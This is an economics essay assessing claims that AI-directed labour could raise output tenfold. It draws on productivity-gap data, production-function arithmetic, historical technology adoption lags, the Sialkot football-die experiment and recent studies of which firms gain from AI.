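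The risk researcher David Manheim objected that the calculation assumes worker productivity follows a bell curve. If a few people are instead many times more productive than average, copying the best would raise output much more. Manheim argued that counts such as dishes cooked hide these extreme differences because they miss quality, consistency and the ability to work at a larger scale. The writer Benjamin Todd answered that studies usually find a bell curve even with objective measures of output, though they may miss effects such as a worker's influence on team morale.

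In another reply, a commenter doubted that manual workers already in the top tenth could improve their quality and consistency enormously, or that today's unproductive workers could reach the top 0.1 percent even with ideal coaching. The commenter accepted that the gains could be much larger if AI redesigned factories from scratch. Manheim had no data showing fat tails in manual work, but thought the numbers firms collect wouldn't show them.

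Other work also contains evidence of skew. The LessWrong post *AI's most important number has never been measured* points out that Hunter and colleagues themselves described output as positively skewed, with the best workers further above the mean than a bell curve implies. In a footnote on robots, Davidson and Hadshar cite a study that measured performance in dollars and found that workers one, two and three standard deviations above average were worth 2, 7 and 25 times as much as the median worker.

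Some jobs don't allow a 25-fold gap between workers, so replacing the worker factor of 2 with 25 would make a tenfold rise look easier than it is. A salesperson can win a contract worth 25 times a colleague's, but a bricklayer can't lay 25 times as many bricks. Aguinis (2015) found that star performers are rarer under some working conditions than others. They are probably rare on a production line, because the slowest machine limits everyone on it.

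### Better firms already employ better workers

Suppose Bakery B bakes 1.5 times as much bread as Bakery A, partly because its bakers are 10 percent faster. If AI coaching made A's bakers 10 percent faster, A would go from 400 loaves a day to 440. Copying B's methods would then take A to 600. Multiplying the worker gain of 1.1 by the full gap of 1.5 gives 660 loaves, which is more than Bakery B makes.

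Davidson and Hadshar's worker factor comes from differences within firms, but coaching everyone to the top level would also remove whatever part of the gap between firms comes from better staff. Multiplying the gains would count that part twice.

In the Danish study by Fox and Smeets, adjusting for worker quality removed about 17 percent of the log gap between firms, which gives one estimate of the overlap. Removing the same share from Davidson and Hadshar's factor for firms would reduce it from 3 to about 2.5.

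The adjustment could be too large because it relies partly on wages, and Cunningham and colleagues note that productive firms may pay high wages for reasons other than their workers' skill. It could also be too small, because schooling and experience are incomplete measures of skill. Blackwood, Cunningham and colleagues also find in *Job Tasks, Worker Skills, and Productivity* that differences in tasks and skills help explain productivity gaps between businesses. The McKinsey Global Institute reports that leading firms attract more skilled people and invest 2.6 times as much in technology and other intangible assets, such as research.

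Good workers and good management might also make each other more effective, as machines and management training did in Italy. The combined gain would then be larger than these separate estimates suggest.

### Twice as many workers with the same equipment

Davidson and Hadshar say that moving office workers into manual jobs "could easily be another 2X", but they cite no evidence for that figure. Even if the manual workforce doubled, output would double only if equipment and materials did too.

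Suppose a building site has one crane and ten bricklayers. Ten more bricklayers would lay more bricks, but they would spend more time waiting for the crane. Economists often describe this with a Cobb-Douglas function, the form that Fox and Smeets use to measure TFP. If labour receives 60 percent of value added:

output = TFP × capital^0.4 × labour^0.6

Doubling labour multiplies output by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. Output per manual worker falls by 24 percent and TFP stays the same, because the gain comes entirely from using more labour.

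The gain is smaller when workers are poor substitutes for equipment. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other, and it is 1 in a Cobb-Douglas function. An elasticity of 0.5 means that if wages fell by 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment, firms would use only about 5 percent more labour per machine. With capital, labour and output all set to 1 today, the function becomes:

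output = 1 ÷ (0.4 ÷ capital + 0.6 ÷ labour)

Doubling labour now gives 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.3), or about 1.4 times the output. Output could never exceed 2.5 times today's level, no matter how many workers joined.

The best argument for the full factor of 2 is that the new workers could work night shifts on the same cranes and machines, which would double equipment hours along with labour. That would only help where the equipment now stands idle at night.

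Faster workers face a similar limit. One exceptional warehouse worker can unpack twice as much because colleagues leave the trucks and shelves free. If everyone worked twice as fast, the warehouse would need more deliveries and storage space. For a whole economy, it is therefore safer to treat doubling a worker's ability like adding a second worker who shares the same equipment.

The newcomers also make the worker factor harder to achieve. Davidson and Hadshar measure it from today's average manual worker, but a former accountant would start well below the average bricklayer and need to improve more to reach the same level.

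### Low, middle and high cases

All three cases below apply to US manufacturing and keep the amount of equipment fixed. The gains for firms come from the catch-up formula and 2021 BLS data. The cases leave out gains from moving resources between firms, which overlap with catch-up.

 

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level that weaker firms reach | 30 percent of the way to the 90th percentile | 75th percentile | Two standard deviations above the middle |
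| Overlap with better workers | None, since only management improves | 17 percent of the log gap | 17 percent of the log gap |
| Gain in TFP | 1.12x | 1.23x | 1.75x |
| The same gain if materials grow with output | 1.25x | 1.5x | 3.1x |
| Output of the average worker, given enough equipment | 1.2x | 1.4x | 2x |
| Number of manual workers | 1.2x | 1.5x | 2x |
| Elasticity of substitution | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
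| Gain from better and extra workers together | 1.2x | 1.6x | 2.3x |
| **Total output, and materials needed** | **1.5x** | **2.4x** | **7x** |

In the high case, there are twice as many workers and each is twice as good, which amounts to four times as much labour. With the same equipment, that multiplies output by 4^0.6, or 2.3. Better-run firms multiply output by another 3.1, for a total of about 7 times. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and equipment were 0.5, the total would be 5.6 times.

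The worker gains in the low and middle cases correspond to one and two standard deviations in simple manual jobs. The growth in the manual workforce is a guess in all three cases, because it depends on how many office workers lose their jobs and what they do next.

The results depend most on the supply of materials. If factories could get only 19 percent more material, which is the spare capacity of American producers of crude materials, the same equations give 1.4x, 1.7x and 2.9x. Even those figures are optimistic for physical goods, because to reach 2.9x, factories would have to make almost two and a half times as much from each ton of material, which is impossible for most products unless their design changes.

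### What a tenfold rise would require

Starting from the high case, output would reach ten times today's level if factories also had about 2.4 times as much equipment, or ran their existing equipment for 2.4 times as many hours. A factory that operates 40 hours a week could run for 96, but one that already operates around the clock would need more machines. Mines, farms and power stations would also have to supply ten times as much, unless the economy switched to products that need less material and energy.

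Treating better workers as extra labour may understate the gains where equipment has spare capacity. If doubling each worker's skill doubled output, the high case would rise from 7x to about 9x. That is close to Davidson and Hadshar's figure, but it still assumes that almost every worker and firm reaches the level of today's very best.

Adding equipment is possible but takes time. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that US manufacturing produces about half the value of its own buildings and machines each year, so doubling them would take about two years if everything it made went into new factories. That growth would come from investment as well as from directing workers better.

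The paper's appendix on robots says the combined sixfold gain from better workers and firms "seems aggressive" and uses 2x to 4x instead. The same caution applies to AI-directed labour once existing factories are full. Multiplying 2x to 4x by the 1.5x gain from doubling the manual workforce gives three to six times current output, before any limit on materials.

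## How long do weaker firms take to adopt better methods?

None of these estimates includes the time firms need to change. Better methods have taken from about four years to about four decades to spread, even when clearly profitable. New technologies now reach most countries much sooner after their invention than they once did, but weaker firms seem to have become slower at catching up with the best. AI could shorten the lag by doing some of the work of adopting a new method, though researchers disagree about how much difference that would make.

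### An S-shaped curve

Few firms use a new method at first. Others follow once they see it work, and adoption slows again when only reluctant firms and those with little to gain are left. A graph of the share of firms using the method therefore looks like a stretched letter S. Economists often describe it with a logistic curve:

share of firms using the method = *K* ÷ (1 + e^(−*b*(*t* − *m*)))

Here *t* is the year, *K* is the share of firms that will eventually use the method, *m* is the year when half of those firms have started using it, and *b* sets the speed of adoption. Adoption takes 4.4 ÷ *b* years to rise from 10 to 90 percent of the eventual users.

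Suppose a country has 1,000 bakeries, and all of them will eventually adopt a better baking schedule. If *b* is 0.5 and the halfway point is ten years away, 7 bakeries use the schedule today, 76 will use it in five years, 500 in ten and 924 in fifteen.

After the first bakery in a country adopts the schedule, national bread output hardly changes until hundreds of others follow. Even a chain that has adopted the schedule may use it in only one of its ten shops. The tenfold claim depends on firms throughout a country using the better method, which can happen decades after the first firm adopts it.

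### How long past methods took

Hybrid corn, which US farmers began planting widely in the 1930s, spread unusually fast. The economist Zvi Griliches fitted logistic curves to its adoption in a 1957 study. In Iowa the curve's rate parameter, *b*, was about 1, so hybrids went from 10 to 90 percent of their eventual share of corn land in little more than four years. In Alabama adoption started roughly a decade later and was about half as fast. Seed companies had to breed separate hybrids for each region and began where they expected the most sales. Farmers also switched faster where they had more to gain per acre.

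A farmer could try hybrid seed in one field and see the result at harvest. Electricity was much harder for factories to adopt. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David pointed out that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened. Their share reached about half around 1920.

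Many factories at first replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts that carried power to each machine. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and use lighter, single-storey buildings. Owners had little reason to abandon a factory that still worked, so many waited until they needed a new one.

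Large firms can be slow too. A 1961 study by Edwin Mansfield found that by-product coke ovens and continuous annealing lines each took more than ten years to reach half of the major US iron and steel firms, though all of these firms eventually adopted them (cited in Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017, *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*).

Lags between countries used to be longer still. In a 2010 study of 15 technologies in 166 countries, Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. Comin and Martí Mestieri (2018) estimated that the lag fell from more than a century for steamships to around 15 years for personal computers and less than 10 for the internet.

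Comin and Mestieri also found that poor countries now get new technologies almost as early as rich ones, but the gap between them in how intensively they use those technologies has grown. Earlier arrival in a country therefore doesn't imply faster spread among its firms.

### Are the best firms pulling away?

*The Best versus the Rest* (Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, 2019) compares the most productive 5 percent of firms in each industry with all the others, using company accounts from 24 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The table shows how fast average labour productivity grew in each group between 2001 and 2013, in log points (1 log point is about 1 percent).

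| | Top 5 percent, per year | Other firms, per year | Increase in the ratio between them over 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 2.8 | 0.6 | 30% |
| Services | 3.6 | 0.4 | 47% |

By 2013 the top group was three to four times as productive as the rest. Its members change from year to year, so the same few companies did not necessarily keep getting further ahead.

More machinery per worker explains little of the widening of the productivity gap. Higher prices relative to costs explain less than a third of it in services and almost none in manufacturing. Official US figures for manufacturing show a much smaller change, but they compare the 75th and 25th percentiles of productivity and so leave out the top 5 percent.

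A gap can widen because leaders speed up or because followers slow down. Andrews and colleagues tested for the second cause with this equation:

a firm's TFP growth = *δ* × last year's gap with the frontier + *γ* × growth of the frontier + other factors

The catch-up speed, *δ*, fell by almost 30 percent between the late 1990s and 2010–2014, mostly before the financial crisis. For example, if firms used to close 10 percent of the gap each year and now close 7 percent, halving the gap takes almost ten years instead of six and a half, even if the frontier doesn't move.

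Andrews and colleagues suggest several causes for the widening gap. In software and data services, the best firm can serve extra customers at almost no cost and take most of the market. Knowledge may also spread more slowly, perhaps because new methods depend more on skills and ways of working that outsiders can't easily copy. Weak competition may reduce the pressure to improve. The gap widened most in industries where governments had done least to open markets to new competitors. Unprofitable firms had also become more likely to survive.

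AI might help knowledge spread faster, but better advice would do little about the other causes.

Industries where the gap widened more also had slower productivity growth overall. This suggests that the gap widened partly because weaker firms slowed down, since faster growth among the leaders alone would have raised the industry average.

Cette, Corde and Lecat (2018), however, found in *Firm-level productivity dispersion and convergence* that weaker French firms were catching up as fast as before, even though the productivity spread between firms had grown. They think the spread grew because labour and capital had more difficulty moving to more productive firms. AI advice would do less to fix that than to help weaker firms adopt better methods.

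Berlingieri, Calligaris and colleagues (2024), in *Last but Not Least*, studied the least productive 40 percent of firms in 13 countries from 1995 to 2014. These firms tended to grow faster than the rest. Many were young and still learning, and others may have been recovering from a bad year. But they caught up more slowly in industries that rely heavily on digital technology and skilled staff, and catch-up slowed over time. The disadvantage in those industries was larger in countries where workers' education matched their jobs poorly or where small firms paid much more than large ones to borrow.

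AI could reduce the skills problem by explaining unfamiliar software or training staff. But if firms need skilled staff and must reorganise to use AI well, weaker firms could fall further behind.

The productivity gap between frontier firms and the rest seems to have kept widening until at least 2020. The OECD's *The Global Forum on Productivity at 10* extends the comparison to that year and finds that labour productivity was still growing faster at the frontier. CompNet's *Firm Productivity Report* (2025), which uses official data on European firms, concludes that the pandemic widened the gap. Its 2022 data lack France and Germany, and its 2023 data cover only four small or middle-sized countries, so they reveal little about the period since ChatGPT's release. *Rewiring Europe* (2026) still identifies the weak spread of innovation between firms as the main limit on Europe's productivity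 growth.

### A better way to cut footballs

A method can fail to spread even when someone gives it away. Atkin and colleagues found this in Sialkot, a Pakistani city where 135 firms made about 30 million footballs a year.

Most of the balls had 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels. Workers cut the panels from sheets of artificial leather by placing a metal die (a shaped cutter) on the sheet and bringing down a press. Cutting hexagons wasted only about 8 percent of a sheet because they fit together without gaps. Pentagons leave gaps, so even experienced cutters wasted 20 to 24 percent.

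The economists paid a consultant $4,125 to find an improvement, but he couldn't. Then one of them, Eric Verhoogen, saw a YouTube video of a Chinese factory cutting pentagons in a different pattern. He and an architect designed a die that staggered the pentagons, so that each sheet yielded at least 272 instead of about 250. They later learned that mathematicians already knew the pattern and that it was in Wikipedia's article on pentagons.

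The new die saved a typical firm materials worth about 1 percent of its total costs. Cutters' wages were less than half a percent of costs, so even if cutting pentagons took twice as long, the firm would still save about 0.8 percent of its costs. That would raise its profits by roughly a tenth. A typical firm could recover the cost of switching, including the price of the die, in about six weeks.

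In May 2012 the economists gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms. They gave another 18 firms $300 in cash, the value of the die, and gave 79 firms nothing. They expected the first group to start using the die quickly and planned to study how it spread to the others.

Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 firms had made more than 1,000 balls with the new die. One of the city's largest firms, which had received nothing, had also adopted the die and bought 40 of them. It paid its cutters a monthly salary plus a bonus.

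More than 90 percent of the firms paid cutters by the piece. The new die slowed cutters down while they learned to use it. If a cutter worked 20 percent more slowly at the same piece rate, he would lose 20 percent of his hourly pay, while the owner kept all the savings on material. The most common reason firms gave for not adopting the die was resistance from workers. Some cutters told the owners that the die didn't work well, and the owners believed them.

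In September 2013 the economists tested this explanation on the 31 firms from the first group that were still in business. They reminded 16 firms about the benefits of the die and offered another demonstration. They gave the other 15 the same reminder, told the owner about the conflict over pay, and offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, about a month's earnings each. To get the money, the workers had to show the owner that they could use the new die.

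| | Reminder only | Reminder, explanation and bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 16 | 15 |
| Had not yet adopted the die | 13 | 13 |
| Accepted the bonus offer | – | 8 |
| Adopted within six months | 0 | 5 |

One more firm in the reminder group adopted the die in the following six months. The numbers are small, but the effect was statistically significant in tests designed for small samples. Owners could have paid both bonuses from the first month's savings, which would have been $413 for a typical firm. Atkin and colleagues suggest that owners either didn't think of changing the pay scheme or found the change too much trouble for a saving of this size.

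Eight of the 13 firms in the bonus group still didn't adopt the die within six months, so pay was probably not the only obstacle. The owners in that group also received an explanation that the others didn't. Atkin and colleagues argue that extra attention alone can't account for the result, but the experiment didn't test the explanation and the bonus separately.

Common explanations for slow adoption don't fit this case well. The firms sold almost everything abroad in competitive markets, and the die required almost no other changes to production. The workers also controlled what the owners knew, whereas the iron mine managers could see their machines standing idle.

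An AI adviser in Sialkot might have found the cutting pattern. With a camera, it could also have counted the pentagons from each sheet, so that the owner didn't have to rely on the cutter's word. It could have recommended the bonus, but the owner would still have had to pay it, and cutters who distrusted the camera could have worked slowly in front of it.

### Would AI spread faster?

Binder expects AI that can do all human cognitive work to spread more like skilled workers than like cars or trains. Cars needed roads and petrol stations, whereas a company can put a skilled new employee to work in its existing offices. If AI is similar, it could learn how a firm operates and adapt to it, so the firm would have much less adapting to do. Binder adds that nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a few more years for it to spread would make little difference in the long run.

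Some conditions for fast adoption already exist. The National Academies point out that many firms have the data and cloud computing that AI needs, and that to many users it is just a new app. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), Appel, McCrory and colleagues note that AI reached in two years a level of use that took the internet about five. Personal computers took about 20 years from the first mass-market model to reach most US homes. They credit the economist Anton Korinek with the idea that AI could speed up its own spread by working out how it can be used in new settings, as skilled workers did for earlier technologies.

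But these comparisons measure how many people use a technology, and an employee can use a chatbot every day even if their firm hasn't changed how it works. Appel and colleagues also found signs that AI needs a lot of background information to do complex tasks well, so some firms may first have to reorganise their data and operations, at considerable cost.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more. For example, AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials would still take years. They don't treat such limits as fixed, and want researchers to ask how drug testing could become faster. The article sets out the views of a new research organisation and doesn't estimate how long the lags will be. In an earlier essay for the Knight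 First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI use in safety-critical work lags decades behind invention, which would affect chemical plants more than bakeries.

The disagreement is partly about different kinds of AI. Binder wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to the AI he describes, so his comparison with skilled workers is not a forecast for the tools firms have now. His argument is stronger for Davidson and Hadshar's scenario, which assumes AI of roughly that kind. An AI that can schedule deliveries, track defects and train new staff would remove much of the work that made good management practices slow to adopt in the Indian weaving firms.

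But even skilled people can't change a firm at once. Bloom and colleagues found that a company seems to need at least three years to change the practices of a plant it buys. An AI adviser would usually have less authority than an owner.

New firms could avoid this problem by using AI from the start and taking customers from firms that don't change. American minimills spread in a similar way over several decades, but firms that need little equipment could grow much faster.

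Binder's point about delay is sound for his own question, whether an automated economy would eventually grow very fast. It doesn't support a claim about what will happen "within a few years", because a lag of five or ten years would make that claim wrong even if output later rose tenfold.

### The same gain over 3, 10 or 30 years

The speed of adoption also determines whether a one-time gain looks like a boom or like ordinary growth. If output rises by a factor of *g* over *n* years, average yearly growth is:

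*g*^(1/*n*) − 1

The table applies this to four of the gains estimated earlier. The growth comes on top of whatever the economy would have achieved anyway.

| One-time gain | Over 3 years | Over 10 years | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.12x (weaker US factories close 30 percent of the gap to the 90th percentile) | 3.8% a year | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 1.52x (they reach the 90th percentile) | 15% | 4.3% | 1.4% |
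| 2.4x (middle case, with more workers and materials) | 34% | 9.1% | 3.0% |
| 10x (Davidson and Hadshar) | 115% | 26% | 8.0% |

Output after thirty years is the same whether the gain comes quickly or slowly. But a 12 percent gain spread over thirty years would be hard to distinguish from the usual ups and downs in productivity growth, while the same gain over three years would almost triple US productivity growth from its normal rate of 2.1 percent a year.

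Growth would start slowly, speed up, and then slow again, because adoption follows an S-curve. Suppose a method raises a factory's output by 52 percent and takes ten years to go from 10 to 90 percent of factories. When 1 percent of factories use it, its spread adds only about 0.2 percent a year to total output. About ten years later, when half of them use it, its spread adds 4.5 percent a year. Weak early growth would therefore be a poor guide to the size of the final gain.

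## Are weaker firms gaining more from AI than strong ones?

Most of the evidence so far suggests that weaker firms aren't gaining more from AI than strong ones. Productive and well-managed firms are more likely to use AI, and nine in ten executives report no effect on productivity yet. The main exception is a Chinese online marketplace, where AI tools raised sales by the largest percentage at the smallest firms. No published study seems to have measured whether AI has changed the spread of productivity across firms.

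### Which firms use AI

Surveys disagree widely about how many firms use AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, and found that 69 percent of firms used it. The OECD (2026) puts the share at 20.2 percent in its member countries in 2025.

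Part of the disagreement comes from how surveys word their questions. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) reports that in one US survey, 7 percent of firms said they used AI to produce goods or services, but 17 percent said they used it in any business function. Estimates also depend on whether they give large firms more weight. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, based on a US Census survey, reports that 18 percent of firms use AI but that these firms employ 32 percent of workers.

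The surveys do agree that stronger firms use AI more. Yotzov and colleagues found higher use among more productive, larger and better-paying firms. The OECD found that the most productive firms adopt AI at nearly twice the rate of the least productive, and warns that this could widen the gap between them.

Business records show a similar pattern. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's data to compare US public companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, with those that didn't. The median buyer had revenue of $2.3 billion, against $210 million for the median non-buyer. Among companies of similar size in the same industry, one with twice the revenue per employee was 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points more likely to buy. Buyers also tended to have fewer buildings and machines per worker than similar companies, so this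 kind of AI is spreading fastest where physical production matters least. Some non-buyers may use a competitor's AI.

None of this shows that AI made these firms productive. *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI* (Calvino, Costa and Haerle, 2026) found that AI users in 15 OECD countries were more productive than other firms, but part of the difference came from their more skilled staff and better digital systems. Chatterji and colleagues found that companies that spent more on research and organisation in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, were more likely to buy it later.

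Poor management may keep a firm from adopting AI. *More than Just Plug & Play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares British firms' management scores in 2020 with their use of AI in 2023. The scores come from a survey that rates management practices much as the US Census survey does. Firms that scored 0.1 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points more likely to use AI. Firms that were good at setting targets were especially likely to use it. Coyle and colleagues found a similar link for cloud computing, but not for robots, specialised software or specialised equipment.

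AI can't have caused management scores recorded three years earlier, though something else, such as an ambitious owner, could explain both. The comparison also leaves out the half of firms that said AI wasn't applicable to their business. Some were probably right, but others may have been badly managed firms that couldn't see a use for it, and an AI adviser would most need to reach those firms.

Experience with one new way of working may also make it easier for firms to adopt the next. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) links firms' earlier adoption of remote work to their later use of generative AI, and suggests that such differences in adoption could make productivity gaps between firms persist.

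Higher adoption among strong firms widens the gap unless weak firms gain more from using AI. Suppose 40 percent of strong firms and 20 percent of weak ones use AI, and each firm that uses it becomes 4 percent more productive. Average productivity then rises by 1.6 percent among strong firms and 0.8 percent among weak ones. For the weak group to keep pace, the firms in it that use AI would have to gain 8 percent each.

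### Most executives see no effect yet

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89 percent of executives said AI had not affected their firm's labour productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90 percent said it had not affected employment. These are opinions, and executives could easily miss a small effect. If a firm's sales per employee rise by 3 percent, its finance director can't easily tell whether AI contributed one percentage point of that or none.

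The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years. They expect output to rise by 0.8 percent and employment to fall by 0.7 percent, so about half of the productivity gain would come from having fewer employees. Executives at larger and better-paying firms expect larger gains, which would widen the gap if they are right.

American executives are more optimistic and expect a gain of 2.25 percent over three years. At that pace, US factories would take about fifteen years to gain 12 percent, which is what the catch-up formula gives if weaker plants close 30 percent of their gap to the 90th percentile.

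The effects are small partly because most firms use AI for only a few things. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 percent of US firms with AI use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Only 2 percent report cutting jobs because of it. Firms that use AI more broadly tend to perform better, but this may be because strong firms find it easier to use AI in more places.

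The Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay*, published in October 2026, gives another reason. Software developers with AI tools write more than three times as much code but release only 30 percent more software, because people still have to check, test and launch it. The bread factory had the same problem when a faster mixer only made dough pile up in front of the oven. Only one organisation in four has changed how it works to get the most from AI.

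The Institute uses the term "AI ambition gap" for the benefits that businesses could get from AI but don't yet get, and estimates that closing it would add 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points a year to British productivity growth. Over ten years, this would make the country 5 to 7 percent more productive. This gap is different from the one between weak and strong firms, since a frontier firm can also be getting far less from AI than it could, so the estimate isn't a forecast of weaker firms catching up. Bytes Technology Group, a British technology company, commissioned the research.

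### Why productivity may fall before it rises

A new technology can make firms look less productive at first, even if it later helps them. In 2021, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve, because a graph of productivity dips and then climbs like a J. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) explains that firms first have to spend time and money on activities such as training and redesigning their work, which produce no immediate output that statisticians can measure.

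Suppose Bakery A's staff spend 4 of their 40 daily hours recording sales and learning to use an AI scheduling system. They bake 360 loaves instead of 400, and measured labour productivity falls from 10 loaves an hour to 9. In those four hours they also develop a better way of running the bakery, but statisticians don't count it as output. When the system is ready, the staff go back to baking for all 40 hours and make 460 loaves, or 11.5 an hour. Measured TFP is now too high, because statisticians don't count the earlier training and data collection as capital.

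In this example, the dip comes from what statisticians leave out. Firms can also suffer real losses, as when an AI system searching for the best oven temperature burns some bread while it tries different settings.

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found signs of disruption in US factories. They worked with the Census Bureau on a 2021 survey that covered technologies such as machine vision and the use of AI in tasks such as maintenance and sales forecasting. About 23 percent of plants used some AI. The table shows three comparisons of how productivity differed when AI use was one standard deviation higher.

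| Comparison | Difference in productivity |
|---|---|
| Plants in 2021 with similar equipment, staff and management | −1.3% |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | about −2% |
| Plants in 2021 that adopted AI only because they had the expertise | about −44% |

The last estimate is meant to isolate AI's effect on productivity. Plants that reported a lack of AI expertise used less AI, and McElheran and colleagues assume that this lack affected productivity only by reducing AI use. The result applies to about 3 percent of plants, which had less of their information in digital form than most. Even for these plants, a loss of 44 percent is hard to believe as a typical effect, and it depends on an assumption nobody can fully test. The smaller estimates are more plausible, but other differences between plants or changes within firms could explain part of them.

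The estimate is still relevant to whether weaker firms can catch up. Firms eager to adopt AI early often have good data and a clear use for it. Weaker firms that adopt later, under pressure from customers or rivals, may be more like the plants in the last row of the table.

Plants that used more AI also held larger stocks of half-finished goods, had more robots and employed fewer workers, which suggests they were reorganising production. Firms already using AI in 2017 that were still in business in 2021 had grown faster in sales, employment and labour productivity than other surviving firms. This fits the rising part of the J-curve. But leaving out firms that closed could make the later gains look larger than they were, and the data can't show when the gains outweighed the initial losses.

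Most of the losses occurred in plants at least 25 years old. Among younger plants, those with AI use one standard deviation higher had about 2 percent more growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021.

McElheran and colleagues attribute about half of the loss at old plants to a decline in structured management practices. After adopting AI, these plants were less likely to tell all workers about production targets or have ordinary employees review performance figures. Similar practices raised productivity in the Indian weaving firms. An AI system that replaces such practices could therefore make a plant less productive, at least for a while, even if its predictions are good.

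Many of the least productive firms are young, so AI could help them catch up if it suits young firms better. But other weak firms are old, and a badly run forty-year-old factory would be among the plants most likely to lose.

McElheran and colleagues estimate that plants without AI were about 40 percent more productive per worker if other plants in the same firm used it, perhaps because AI at one site produces knowledge that the others can use. Like the 44 percent loss, this estimate is very large and depends on the same kind of assumption. If even part of the effect is real, it favours large firms, because an independent workshop has no other plants to learn from.

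### Companies that build their own AI

Newer data show productivity gains at large companies. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) measured US public companies' AI investment by how many workers with AI skills they employed. Productivity grew about one percentage point a year faster from 2018 to 2024 at companies whose AI investment was one standard deviation higher, according to the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*. Over six years, that adds up to roughly 6 percent.

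Babina and colleagues trace the gains to organisation capital, the lasting knowledge built into a company's systems and ways of working. The gains appeared where workers with AI skills were building this knowledge, and they took several years to appear. This supports the idea behind the J-curve, but a firm with no AI specialists would find it harder to achieve the same gains.

French data also show a difference between building AI and buying it. Castellacci reports that companies that developed their own AI were more productive even after researchers accounted for the strengths that led them to adopt it. Among companies that bought AI from others, the advantage disappeared after the same adjustment. Weak firms will mostly buy AI, so the higher productivity of today's AI users may be a poor guide to what weak firms would gain.

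Castellacci reviews 44 studies of AI in firms and concludes that the productivity effects are positive on average but limited. In *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, Colajanni found that AI use and labour productivity rose together in Europe between 2021 and 2025, and that smaller firms lagged in adoption in every country. The correlation between AI use and productivity could also arise if firms buy AI when business is going well.

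Another study of large American companies finds no productivity gain. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, used a language model to read companies' annual reports from 2016 to 2025 and score how deeply they used AI. By 2025, 11 percent had built AI deeply into their business, and most of the heavy users were technology companies. Companies with higher scores did not have significantly higher revenue per employee. Profit margins followed a J-curve, lower at companies in the early stages of adoption and higher at those that used AI deeply, but Yu and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the difference.

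These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Babina and colleagues. A company can employ many AI specialists without describing their work in its annual report, and revenue per employee is a cruder measure than productivity adjusted for other inputs. Neither study covers the small and badly run firms that have the most to gain from catching up.

### A marketplace where the smallest firms gained most

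The best evidence that AI can help small firms more comes from China. *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies an e-commerce platform that built AI into the software its sellers already used to run their shops. From April 2024, the AI could write product descriptions and make images and videos. From July, it could also suggest products and suppliers, compare a shop with its competitors and help with customer service. Sellers got a free month and then paid 99 yuan (about $14) a month.

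Barwick and colleagues focused on sellers with annual sales below 5 million yuan, about $700,000. They matched sellers that started using the AI with similar ones that didn't, and compared how their sales changed. AI raised monthly sales by 51.6 percent, mostly because shops received more orders. A separate method, designed to account for sellers choosing whether to use the AI, gave similar results.

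The smallest sellers had the largest percentage gains. In theory, capable sellers could have gained either more or less than others, because they have less to learn from AI but may be better at choosing which suggestions to use. On this platform, AI seems to have helped sellers more when they lacked skills or information of their own.

Part of the gain came from efficiency, as sellers that used AI produced more listings and spent less staff time on each order. Another part came from giving customers better information, which helped them find products that suited them. Sales grew more in categories where customers had previously had the most trouble finding the right product, so sellers using AI didn't just take orders from sellers that didn't use it.

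The study doesn't show that unproductive firms caught up with the most productive ones. Sales can rise without productivity rising, since a shop that sells 50 percent more clothes also has to buy 50 percent more clothes. Small sellers aren't necessarily unproductive, and the main results leave out the platform's larger sellers.

The platform example does show how AI might reach firms that can't build it or reorganise around it. The platform developed the models, supplied the data and fitted the tools to software that thousands of shops used. A factory with its own mix of old machines and paper records can't get a ready-made system as easily.

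Preliminary findings in CITP's *AI Trade and Firm Dynamics*, a briefing on AI and exports, suggest that AI mainly increased small firms' sales at home, while large firms sold more abroad. The findings concern sales rather than productivity.

### Has the gap between firms changed?

The official US figures on productivity gaps between factories end before ChatGPT's release, and CompNet's latest European data cover few countries. Even up-to-date figures would probably show little change so far. In the earlier example, where twice as many strong firms used AI and every user gained 4 percent, Syverson's productivity ratio between plants at the 90th and 10th percentiles would rise from 1.92 to about 1.94. Data cleaning alone changes the measured gap by far more.

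A convincing study would rank firms by productivity before they adopted AI, then compare users and non-users that started at the same level. Measuring only how much weak firms improve after adopting AI would be misleading because, at the rate productivity gaps usually fade, a plant at the 10th percentile would typically gain 7 to 14 percent relative to the middle of its industry within a year without AI.

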